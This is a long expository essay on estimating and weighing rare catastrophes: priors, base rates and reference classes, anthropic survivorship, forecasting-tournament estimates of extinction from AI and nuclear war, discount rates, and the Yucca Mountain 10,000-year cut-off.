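In *Prior Probabilities*, the physicist Jaynes (1968) argued that two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities, and that this can sometimes determine a prior. Two people estimating an unknown rate, one measuring time in days and the other in years, should reach equivalent answers. The prior that satisfies this requirement gives equal probability to every factor of ten, so a rate between one in 1,000 and one in 100 is as likely as one between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Norton objects that the two people know how their units are related, so they are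 not in exactly the same position. The prior is plausible but not logically required.

This prior also needs limits, because its probabilities cannot add up to one if the rate could be anything above zero. Suppose a planner sets the limits at one in a million and one in 100 a year. The midpoint, with half the probability on either side, is one in 10,000, or 0.01%. The expected rate is much higher:

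mean = (0.01 − 0.000001) ÷ ln(0.01 ÷ 0.000001) ≈ 0.0011, or 0.11% a year

That is about eleven times the midpoint. Nearly all of it comes from the highest rates:

| Hazard rate per year | Probability | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 25% | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 25% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 25% | 0.010% |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 25% | 0.098% |

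Uncertainty about a small risk can be a reason to give it more weight. For next year's decision, the cost–loss rule uses the mean probability. If protection costs 1 and the loss is 2,000, protection is worthwhile when that probability exceeds 0.05%. A planner who used the midpoint instead would do nothing, while one who accounted for the uncertainty would protect. Over a century, the midpoint rate implies a 1% chance of disaster, but averaging over the whole range gives almost 9%.

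A skeptic can object that the planner has created this risk by choosing the limits. Raising the upper limit to one in ten would increase the mean about eightfold, to 0.87%, while cutting the lower limit to one in ten million would reduce it only to 0.087%. The upper limit therefore needs justification, which past experience can provide. If the rate were 1% a year, a century without the disaster would have been lucky. After 100 quiet years, the planner's mean falls from 0.11% to 0.075%, and after 1,000 it falls to 0.016%. Someone who started with an estimate of zero could not revise it in response to any evidence.

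### When the base rate is wrong or changes

All this depends on the base rate, or at least on reasonable limits for it, and earthquakes show how badly people can misjudge one. *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) reports that the Japanese government's hazard map gave the area hit by the 2011 Tohoku earthquake less than a 0.1% chance of strong shaking in 30 years. That is at most about once in 30,000 years, but the shaking came within two years. The tsunami overtopped 10-meter sea walls, and more than 19,000 people died or went missing.

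Christchurch in New Zealand also suffered an earthquake in 2011. According to Stein and Friedrich (2014), it shook the ground much harder than the hazard map predicted for the next 10,000 years.

Stein and colleagues blame the short record for much of the failure at Tohoku. Magnitude 9 earthquakes happen less than once a decade worldwide, and instruments have measured them reliably only since about 1950. Many seismologists assumed the largest known earthquake in each zone was the largest possible. They expected nothing above magnitude 8 off Tohoku, even though geologists had found traces of a huge tsunami that struck there in 869.

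A wrong base rate can be worse than none. In Kamaishi, which had a $1.6 billion breakwater, 935 people died in the 2011 tsunami. Many of them had time to leave after the warnings but stayed because they believed they were safe.

Seismic hazard maps can err in either direction. Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues (2024), in *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?*, found that maps for California, Japan, Italy, Nepal and France seem to predict more shaking than the historical records show. They traced much of the gap to the equations that convert between measures of shaking, so the maps may be less wrong than they look.

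One surprising earthquake also cannot show that a map is wrong. Vanneste, Stein and colleagues (2018), in *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations*, simulated shaking histories for an area whose true rates they knew. The map was right on average, but individual histories varied widely, and rare large earthquakes produced much more shaking than the map showed. Pooling records from many sites gives a better test. *Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations* used about fifty years of records from 143 stations. The models overpredicted how often the most common level of shaking tested would occur, but were compatible with the records at rarer levels. Because there are few cases of such rare shaking to count, the records only weakly support the models' estimates of it, which matter most.

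These failures support premise 3 better than the decline of forecasting skill does. A planner can make the cost–loss calculation without forecasting skill, but the calculation depends on a sound base rate. The failures still do not justify assigning such risks a probability of zero. The damaging mistake at Tohoku was to treat an earthquake as impossible because it was missing from a short record. Stein and colleagues want mapmakers to state their uncertainty and test their maps against simple alternatives, such as assuming the same hazard across a whole region.

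Rates can also change, which is a bigger problem for wars and new technologies than for earthquakes. Suppose a disaster has a yearly chance of 0.1%. If that holds for a century, the total risk is 9.5%. If the rate rises to 1% after 50 years, the total is 42%, and if it falls to 0.01%, the total is about 5%. We cannot tell from the past record which of these will happen. A safeguard that lasts the whole century and costs 1% of the possible loss is worth buying in all three cases. One that costs 20% of the loss is worth buying only if the rate rises, so a planner would have to weigh a range of probabilities instead of using one.

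## Choosing a base rate for rare and unprecedented events

A base rate depends on which past cases we count. Suppose the coastal town has recorded ten great floods in 500 years, six of them in the last 100 years, after farmers cleared the forests upstream. The base rate is then 2% a year for the whole record, 1% for the four centuries before the clearing and 6% for the century since. The planners would probably use 6%, because the hills are still bare, but they would be relying on a fifth of the data. If they narrowed the class further, to years with a wet winter, they would have even fewer floods to count. Next year may belong to several of these classes, and the planners cannot determine from the records alone which one to use. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*.

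In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that versions of the problem arise for all the main accounts of probability, including those that don't define it as a frequency. Someone who treats a probability as a personal degree of belief, for example, still has to decide which past cases should guide that belief.

### The outside view

People often make a simpler mistake and use no reference class. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argue that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They call this the *inside view*, in contrast to the *outside view*, which starts from how similar cases turned out. Their best-known example is a team, including Kahneman, writing a school curriculum in Israel in the 1970s. The members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months.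 One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team finished eight years later.

Kahneman wrote in the McKinsey Quarterly that such an accurate forecast was surely a fluke. He added that the outside view gives a rough idea of the answer "if the reference class is properly chosen".

For newer kinds of events, reasonable people disagree about which base rate to use. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, quote Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro in 2015. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could still use the base rate for failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

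The freedom to choose a reference class makes it easy to cheat. Someone who thinks a danger is exaggerated can compare it with past predictions of doom, which mostly failed, while someone who is worried can compare it with past inventions that armies went on to use. Both can claim to take the outside view, and forecasters sometimes call the resulting argument "reference class tennis". Choosing the classes before looking up their rates makes it harder to pick one for the answer it gives, but people still have to defend their choice.

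### An event that has not happened yet

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the observed frequency over the 81 years up to 2026 is zero. A forecast of zero would still be a mistake, for the reasons already given. A planner needs a way to combine the record with an opinion formed without it.

One method starts with a prior for the yearly chance *p*. A convenient choice is the Beta(1, *b*) distribution, whose density is proportional to (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1). With *b* = 1, every yearly chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Larger values of *b* put more weight on chances near zero. The average yearly chance is 1/(1 + *b*).

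After *n* years without the event, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by (1 − *p*)^*n*, the probability of that many quiet years. The result is a Beta(1, *b* + *n*) distribution, so *b* works like a number of imaginary quiet years added to the real ones. Averaging over this distribution gives a probability of (*n* + *b*)/(*n* + *m* + *b*) that the next *m* years will be quiet too. The probability of at least one event is therefore

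*P* = *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + *b*)

With *b* = 1 and *m* = 1, this is Laplace's *rule of succession*, which gives a chance of 1/83, or 1.2%, for next year. The table shows how *b* affects the estimated chance that someone will use a nuclear weapon in war in the next 100 years.

| *b* | Average yearly chance before seeing the record | Probability of 81 quiet years | Chance of use in the next 100 years |
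|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.2% | 55% |
| 10 | 9% | 11% | 52% |
| 100 | 1% | 55% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 93% | 8.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 99% | 1.0% |

The same 81 years can lead to an answer of 55% or 8.5%, depending on the prior, because 81 real years have little effect on a prior worth 1,000 imaginary ones. The record is evidence against *b* = 1, since under that prior so long a quiet period had only a 1.2% chance. But it gives little basis for choosing between *b* = 100 and *b* = 1,000, whose answers for the next century differ by a factor of four. Tetlock's proliferation experts gave 40% for the century after 1997, which is also what the formula gives for *b* = 100 after the 52 quiet years up to then.

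A planner has to choose *b* without considering the years in which no event occurred. Choosing 1,000 because nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945 counts the same evidence twice.

The answer also depends on where the record starts. These 81 years begin just after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If we include 1945 as a year with an event, the 55% rises to 80% and the 8.5% to 16%. One could argue for leaving 1945 out because only one country had the weapon then and nobody could retaliate, but that is a choice of reference class, which the formula doesn't determine.

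### 200,000 years without extinction

The prior matters much less when the record is long. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years to put an upper bound on the rate of extinction from all natural causes, including unknown ones. If the yearly rate is μ, the probability of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). They calculated how high μ could be before humanity's survival for that long would have been implausibly lucky.

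| Record | Probability of surviving that long at the limit | Limit on the yearly rate | Risk per century at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.11% |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 870,000 | 0.011% |

These are upper limits, so the true rate could be far lower. The rule of succession, applied to the 200,000-year record, gives a probability of about 0.05% for the next century, and raising *b* from 1 to 1,000 hardly changes it.

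The choice of class still matters, because counting the whole genus instead of our own species lowers the limit tenfold. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also compared their limits with other records. The highest fossil-based estimate they cite for mammals, about one extinction per 560,000 years for each species, is well below the limits for our own species but slightly above the limit for the genus.

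### Survivorship

Humanity's record of survival might be worthless for estimating the risk of extinction, because nobody would be here to examine it if humans had died out. If intelligent observers take a very long time to develop, all of them will find a long history of survival behind them, even if most species like theirs died out early.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection by adding to their model the point at which humans become able to study their own past. If that happens by chance at a constant rate, the correction is small however low that rate is. The one-in-a-million limit rises by a factor of about 1.2, and the one-in-ten limit by less than 2. The correction is small because, if extinction were common, most species that developed science would have done so unusually fast and would have a short history. At an extinction rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, a typical observer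 would find only about 1,000 years of survival in the record.

The objection succeeds if it takes a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years to become an observer. Every surviving species would then see the same long record whatever the extinction rate, so it could learn nothing about that rate from the record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing seems to have varied a lot.

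Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that no correction is needed. A Martian whose existence did not depend on anything that happens on Earth could treat humanity's long survival as ordinary evidence of a low extinction rate. A human who knows the same facts has no extra evidence that would justify a different conclusion. On this view, the correction takes for granted that humans lasted long enough to study their past, when that fact is itself evidence against a high rate.

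Thomas compares two ways of studying people who reach 100. A researcher who seeks out centenarians can't tell from their long lives whether their diet was healthy, because anyone who died earlier was never in the sample. A researcher who chose people at random when they were young, and found that they all reached 100, would have good evidence that their diet was healthy. Thomas acknowledges that whether humanity's situation is more like the first study or the second depends partly on disputed questions about how people should reason from their own existence.

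The dispute makes little difference to estimates of natural extinction risk. Unless observers take a nearly fixed time to appear, the correction is much smaller than the tenfold difference between estimates based on how long our species has survived and those based on how long our genus has.

### Why the natural rate does not limit new risks

Our ancestors' survival is evidence only about dangers they faced, and the limits hold only for dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Nuclear weapons have existed for less than 0.1% of the 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. By his estimate, if one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their highest limit.

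The record still helps somewhat with old dangers that modern conditions have made worse. Anyone who puts the annual chance of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 has to explain how modern life raised the risk at least 14-fold, or 870-fold under the lowest limit.

Baum (2023), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, doubts that deep history is very informative about the risk of global catastrophe, as opposed to extinction, even from natural hazards. As ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) explain in *Extinction of the human species*, Baum is concerned that old hazards can now interact with the weaknesses of modern civilization. For example, Baum lists space weather among the potentially large natural risks, and solar storms can now harm people by damaging power grids, which earlier societies did not have.

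Occasionally a new technology does resemble a natural process with a long record. Some people feared that particle colliders might create a black hole or something else that would destroy the Earth. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that cosmic rays frequently cause collisions at much higher energies without catastrophe, which is some evidence that colliders are safe. Even so, estimates of the chance that one collider would cause a disaster ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million. Few other new technologies have a natural equivalent, so researchers usually ask people for their judgment instead.

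### The tournament's estimates for 2100

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did this on a large scale in 2022. Its organizers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years. The table gives median estimates for 2100. The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the third from Narayanan and Kapoor, and the last from a reader's comment on the announcement.

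| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the experts' 6% is about 1 in 1,300 a year and the superforecasters' 1% is about 1 in 7,800. Both are above the highest limit on the natural rate, so even the superforecasters thought new dangers far outweighed natural ones, and neither group can have relied mainly on the record of human survival.

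The organizers report that, in percentage points, experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. But their estimates of extinction risk differ by similar ratios, a factor of 7 for nuclear war and 8 for AI. People who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how fragile humanity is, and not only about AI.

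We can read the AI gap as a dispute over reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor list some that people have tried, including the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. A forecaster who starts with animals that humans drove to extinction will expect a less capable species to do badly against a more capable one. But no earlier technology has caused human extinction, so someone who starts with technologies will need strong evidence to move far from a very low rate.

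A follow-up study with 22 participants partly fits this reading. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, describes a concerned group that put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and a skeptical group that put it at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but hardly changed their minds. The organizers looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring the groups together. The best one was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap. We would expect this if the two groups had started from different reference classes, because a few years of news about AI would give them little reason to switch.

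Timing explains another part of the gap. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, that a broader set of disasters, which included the loss of half the world's population, would occur within the next 1,000 years. Many of the skeptics seem to expect serious danger from AI, but later than the concerned group does.

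In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. They suggest this is consistent with people looking for evidence that supports their view when nobody will check their forecasts for decades.

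### Ignoring the number or ignoring the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on such estimates. They place events on a spectrum according to how well past cases predict them. Past tosses are an excellent guide to a coin's next toss. For car accidents, changing the data set might move the estimate by 20%, which is good enough for an insurer. They consider political events harder to predict, and extinction by AI much harder still. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

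Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is partly political. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. If it banned companies from releasing AI models for anyone to use and modify, it would place a real burden on people who have no reason to trust the forecast behind the ban. They don't object to companies and other private organizations using the same forecasts for their own decisions.

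They also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also penalizes underestimates heavily, which gives an unsure forecaster a reason to round up.

Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement add some evidence for these doubts. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, who are often concerned about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An institute employee thought the wording probably affected tournament participants less, but nobody had tested this.

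Hickman (2024), who worked for Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare or unique events can still be useful in policy. Hickman argues that they complement other tools, such as scenarios, and let people track who has been right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones are worthwhile. So far, though, accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions has not helped show whose estimates for 2100 deserve trust.

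Karger's more modest defense is that writing down probabilities lets people see where they disagree, even if experts and superforecasters are both wrong. Officials who debate these risks already assume they are large enough to matter, but rarely say what probability they have in mind.

A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points to a tension in their position. They write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. It is hard to see how they can be confident of that if the risk is too uncertain to estimate. The commenter accepts that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but asks why they should not also have to help if it is high.

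Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to ignore the probability estimates, but much weaker reasons to ignore the risk. No government could show a skeptic that 3% is a better estimate than 0.38%, or that either is better than 0.01%. A suspected upward bias justifies lowering an estimate, but nobody knows by how much. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but set this possibility aside because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want restrictions.

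That is a principle about who must justify a policy, and it may be a good one for costly bans. But it has no bearing on how likely the disaster is, and their rule for choosing policies would exclude a measure that reduces the risk without eliminating it, even if the true risk were one in ten.

### Using several classes at once

A planner who cannot defend a single reference class can use several, give each a weight, and show how much the estimate changes as the weights vary. The planner should choose the classes and starting weights before looking at the record that will be used to test them.

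For nuclear weapons, suppose the planner considers three priors. The first uses *b* = 1, for complete ignorance of the yearly chance. The second uses *b* = 100, from a class of events with an average rate of about 1% a year, and the third uses *b* = 1,000, from a class with a rate of about 0.1%. To update the weights on these priors, the planner multiplies each starting weight by the probability of 81 quiet years under that prior, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

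| Starting weights (*b* = 1, 100, 1,000) | Weights after 81 quiet years | Chance of use in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1%, 37%, 62% | 19% |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 6%, 35%, 59% | 21% |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 0.2%, 83%, 17% | 31% |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 0.2%, 7%, 93% | 10% |

Putting 80% of the starting weight on *b* = 1 barely changes the answer, because the quiet years count heavily against that prior. The choice between the other two classes matters much more and can triple the result. The planner could therefore report a chance of about 20%, with a range from 10% to 31% that depends mostly on which of those two classes fits better. Research on that choice, perhaps on how often crises between nuclear powers nearly led to war, would be more useful than further work on the formula. A safeguard that is worth its cost at a 5% chance of nuclear use is worth buying without waiting for that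 research, because every row of the table gives a chance at least that high.

To estimate the probability of extinction by AI, the planner has to weight people's judgments instead of rates from past cases. Giving equal weight to the median expert and the median superforecaster produces an estimate of 1.7%. Moving 90% of the weight to the experts gives 2.7%, and moving 90% to the superforecasters gives 0.6%. This range is too narrow because it leaves out the disagreement within each group and any mistake that both groups share. Using the experts' upper quartile of 12% instead of their median would raise the equal-weight estimate to about 6%.

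The equal-weight average depends almost entirely on the higher estimate. Replacing the superforecasters' 0.38% with zero would lower the average only from 1.7% to 1.5%, while replacing the experts' 3% with zero would lower it to 0.2%. A planner with limited time should therefore examine the reasons for the experts' estimate first.

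## Cut-off dates and discount rates as ways to weigh the far future

A planner who has settled on a probability for a distant disaster still has to decide how much the disaster counts. Many people who would not ignore the future outright let its weight depend on the date. One way to do this is a *cut-off*, a date after which nothing counts. If the coastal town plans up to the end of 2100, a flood that December gets full weight and a flood a month later gets none. The other way is a *discount rate*, which shrinks the weight a little every year. At a yearly rate *r*, a harm *t* years ahead gets

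weight = 1 ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

At 3% a year, the weight is 41% after 30 years and 5% after 100.

A cut-off date gives no weight to harms that occur after it. A discount rate never reduces their weight quite to zero, but it can come so close that the difference stops mattering. At 1% a year, eight billion deaths in 10,000 years would count for less than a trillionth of a trillionth of one death today. Anyone who uses such a rate needs a good reason for it, and there are three common ones.

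### Three reasons for a discount

The British government spells out its reasons and puts a number on each. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance for officials who appraise public projects, gives this formula:

*r* = μ*g* + *L* + δ

The table shows the values the Treasury used until October 2026. The last column shows the weight each part alone would give to something 100 years ahead.

| Reason | Symbol | Yearly rate | Weight at 100 years |
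|---|---|---|---|
| Future people will be richer | μ*g* | 2% | 14% |
| The outcome may never arise | *L* | 1% | 37% |
| Later welfare matters less | δ | 0.5% | 61% |
| All three | *r* | 3.5% | 3% |

The first part, the *wealth effect*, rests on the idea that an extra pound does less good for a rich person than for a poor one. The Treasury assumed that consumption per person would grow by 2% a year (*g*), and that doubling someone's consumption halves the value of another pound to them (μ = 1). After a century of such growth, people would consume about seven times as much as today, so an extra pound would do them about a seventh as much good.

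That reasoning works for money but not for every kind of harm. A year of life is not worth less to someone because they are rich, so the Treasury left the wealth effect out of its discount rate for health, which it set at 1.5%. As a result, a health benefit 60 years ahead had a weight of 44%, compared with 15% for other benefits. Summers and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Policymaking for Posterity*, conclude that the greater wealth of future generations may even strengthen the case for preserving environmental amenities. This is plausible because richer people will probably pay more for a wild coastline, and nobody can replace one that is lost.

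The wealth effect can also reverse. Some disasters would leave people much poorer than they are now, and protection is worth most to people who have lost a great deal. The economists Freeman and Groom (2026) make this point about pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the Treasury. They recommend discounting such "social insurance" projects at 1.5% for the first 30 years, half the 3% they recommend for ordinary projects. Many long-range risks are of this kind, so applying the ordinary rate to them undervalues prevention.

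Only the second of the three reasons is about uncertainty. If some catastrophe empties the town in 2060, its sea wall will protect nobody in 2100. When a disaster has a constant yearly chance of making a benefit worthless, the expected value falls by a fixed percentage for each year the benefit lies in the future, exactly as it would under a constant discount rate.

However, the Treasury's 1% is a poor estimate of that chance. Read literally, it implies a 63% chance of catastrophe per century. Freeman and Groom point out that the figure combined the risks of human extinction, individual death and projects becoming obsolete, without saying how much each contributed. They would keep the 1% for most projects, but as an allowance for the tendency of ordinary projects to bring the most benefit when society is already doing well.

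A fixed allowance for catastrophe is particularly misleading when a project aims to prevent the catastrophe. If civilization has a constant 1% chance of ending each year, it will last another 100 years on average. A project that permanently lowered the chance to 0.9% would add about 11 years to that average. An official who keeps *L* at 1% regardless of the project will leave this benefit out of the appraisal.

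The third reason, *pure time preference*, is a moral judgment that welfare matters less because it comes later, even if the people concerned are no richer and are certain to exist. The Treasury cites the Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change, which concluded that pure time preference was not ethically defensible where a decision moves wealth irreversibly from the future to the present. The Treasury kept it in the main rate but told officials to repeat the calculation without it when a project's effects last more than 50 years. Freeman and Groom would also keep pure time preference at 0.5%, though they say good estimates of society's preferences are scarce. They would drop the repeat calculation and have officials publish the undiscounted costs and benefits over time, so that people can debate fairness separately.

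None of the three is a measure of forecasting skill. A discount rate based on skill would have to vary with the topic, because Tetlock's forecasters kept their skill on nuclear proliferation for much longer than on borders. Losing skill also doesn't usually make an event less likely. The town's planners already account for their ignorance about 2070 by using the base rate. If they then discounted a flood that year because they could not foresee it, they would be counting the same ignorance twice.

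### Averaging over uncertain rates

Nobody knows the right rate for the distant future, whatever the reason for discounting. Averaging the plausible rates gives the wrong answer over long periods. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, showed that, in a well-defined sense, the lowest plausible rate should be used instead.

Suppose, for example, that the yearly chance that civilization ends is either 0.01% or 1%, and the two are equally likely. The chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 90% at the lower rate and about 0.004% at the higher rate. The overall chance is the average of the two, about 45%. A planner who instead averaged the yearly rates would get 0.505%, which gives only about a 0.6% chance of lasting 1,000 years. The next table repeats the calculation for other periods.

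| Years ahead | Weight, averaging the two chances of survival | Weight, using the average rate | Constant rate that would give the correct weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.49% |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.39% |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.006 | 0.08% |
| 10,000 | 0.18 | 0.0000000000000000000001 | 0.02% |

The choice of method barely matters at ten years, but by 1,000 years using the average rate understates the weight about 70-fold. The high-hazard case contributes almost nothing to the correct weight by then, because civilization would almost certainly have ended long before. The correct weight is therefore roughly the 50% chance that the hazard is low multiplied by the 90% chance of surviving if it is.

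Bayes' rule gives another way to understand the last column. Someone still alive after 100 years would have evidence that the hazard was low, and should raise the probability of the low rate from 50% to 73%. After 1,000 years, that person could be practically certain of the low rate. The planner can use this argument now, because the benefits only arise in futures where people have survived to enjoy them.

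All this assumes that the rate is unknown but lasting. If the hazard varied independently from year to year, good and bad years would even out, and the average rate would be the right one to use. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000), a working paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, makes the same argument about interest rates, also on the condition that changes persist, and estimates the effect from two centuries of US data. It uses two models, one in which interest rates wander and one in which they return to an average, and the data do not show which is correct. Uncertainty accumulates much faster under the first model, so even two centuries of data, a long record by the standards of economics, leave open how much a harm several centuries away should count.

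An uncertain rate therefore tends to give the far future more weight than a single best guess would, contrary to what people expect when they treat uncertainty as a reason to ignore the far future. But the argument doesn't establish which rates are plausible. A planner who rules out 0.01% and puts the lowest hazard at 0.5% will give very little weight to outcomes 1,000 years away. As with the diffuse priors discussed earlier, the result depends heavily on one end of the range, though here it is the lower end.

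### Government discount schedules

In 2003, the UK introduced discount rates that are lower for years further in the future, and other governments followed. The Treasury says the rates decline because the future values of the formula's parts are uncertain. Each rate in the table applies only to the years in its row, and the figure in brackets is the weight remaining at the end of that period.

| Years ahead | UK rate until October 2026 | Freeman and Groom's proposal, ordinary projects | Freeman and Groom's proposal, social insurance |
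|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 | 3.5% (36%) | 3.0% (41%) | 1.5% (64%) |
| 31–75 | 3.0% (9%) | 2.5% (14%) | 1.0% (41%) |
| 76–125 | 2.5% (3%) | 2.25% (4%) | 0.75% (28%) |

In October 2026 the government cut the headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3%. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part.

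Most of the cut Freeman and Groom recommend in the short-term discount rate comes from a new allowance for rare economic disasters. They subtract half a percentage point because people who might face a disaster have a reason to save more for the future. They also lower assumed growth from 2%, a figure based on the years 1949 to 1999, to 1.5%. But because they raise μ from 1 to 1.25, the wealth effect falls only from 2% to 1.875%.

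Freeman and Groom's evidence for lowering the discount rate after 30 years is less straightforward. They examined British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that its ordinary ups and downs were too small and short-lived to justify much of a decline. A steep decline needs something more, such as a lasting shift to slower growth. Many of the people they surveyed expect growth to drop from 1.5% to 1% over the next century, and the historical record includes some long periods of even slower growth. They conclude that the discount rate should fall by 0.75 percentage points over 100 years, and by little after that. Their judgment is reasonable, but it depends on a forecast of growth over a century, and nobody has a track record of forecasting growth that far ahead.

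Small errors in the discount rate also matter more the further ahead we look. Using 2.5% when the right rate is 2% cuts the weight given to an effect by 14% at 30 years, by nearly half at 125 years and by more than 99% at 1,000 years. Freeman and Groom call very long appraisals "hypersensitive" to the rate and would not use a standard discount rate beyond 125 years. Beyond that point, they want analysts to estimate a project's effects on people's welfare directly.

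In 2003, the US Office of Management and Budget instructed federal agencies, in its *Circular A-4* on regulatory analysis, to discount costs and benefits at both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate represented how people trade present consumption for future consumption, and the 7% rate represented the return on private investment. Agencies could add a lower rate when a rule had important effects on later generations. In 2014, Cropper, Freeman, Groom and Pizer asked whether the US should switch to discount rates that decline over time, as the UK and France had done. A 2023 revision of the circular adopted a main rate of 2%, with lower rates for very distant effects, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to withdraw it and reinstate the 2003 version.

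A discount rate of 7% gives a benefit 100 years away about 0.1% of the weight of the same benefit today, while 3% gives it 5% and 2% gives it 14%. A regulation that prevents a disaster in the 2120s could look excellent or worthless depending on which rate an official uses, even though the ability to foresee the disaster did not change between 2003, 2023 and 2025.

### The 10,000-year limit at Yucca Mountain

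The United States provided a rare public test of a cut-off date. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain, a ridge in the Nevada desert, as the only site the government would study for burying its most radioactive waste. Some of that waste stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. The Energy Policy Act of 1992 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write a safety standard for the site "based upon and consistent with" advice from the National Academy of Sciences.

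In *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995), the Academy's committee found no scientific basis for ending the assessment at 10,000 years. It judged the region's basic geology stable enough to assess most of a repository's physical behavior over on the order of a million years. It recommended applying the standard at whatever time the risk was greatest, and warned that this could be tens or hundreds of thousands of years away.

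The EPA chose 10,000 years anyway. For that period, its 2001 rule limited the dose to a person living near the site to 15 millirem a year, compared with the roughly 300 millirem that Americans receive from natural sources. After that there was no limit, and the Department of Energy, which was to build the repository, only had to calculate the later peak dose and publish it. The EPA argued that longer projections were too uncertain to use in deciding whether to license the site, and that 10,000 years matched its rules for other waste.

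The engineers were designing metal containers to last longer than 10,000 years, and the Department of Energy calculated that the highest doses would occur hundreds of thousands of years in the future. The limit therefore applied while the containers were expected to hold and ended before most of them were expected to fail, so a container that began leaking just after the 10,000-year cut-off would still have met the standard.

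Nevada and several environmental groups sued, and in July 2004 a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the 10,000-year limit in *Nuclear Energy Institute v. EPA*. The court ruled that the agency had not followed the Academy's findings on this point, as Congress required. The judges did not rule that cut-offs are irrational, and the same limit might have survived under a different law. The Academy's finding matters more than the verdict for the argument about forecasting.

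In 2005, the EPA proposed a limit of 350 millirem a year for the period after the first 10,000 years. Its final rule in 2008 lowered that limit to 100 millirem a year, applied it until one million years, and kept the limit of 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years. The agency still considered the later projections less certain, but it now responded with a looser limit instead of none.

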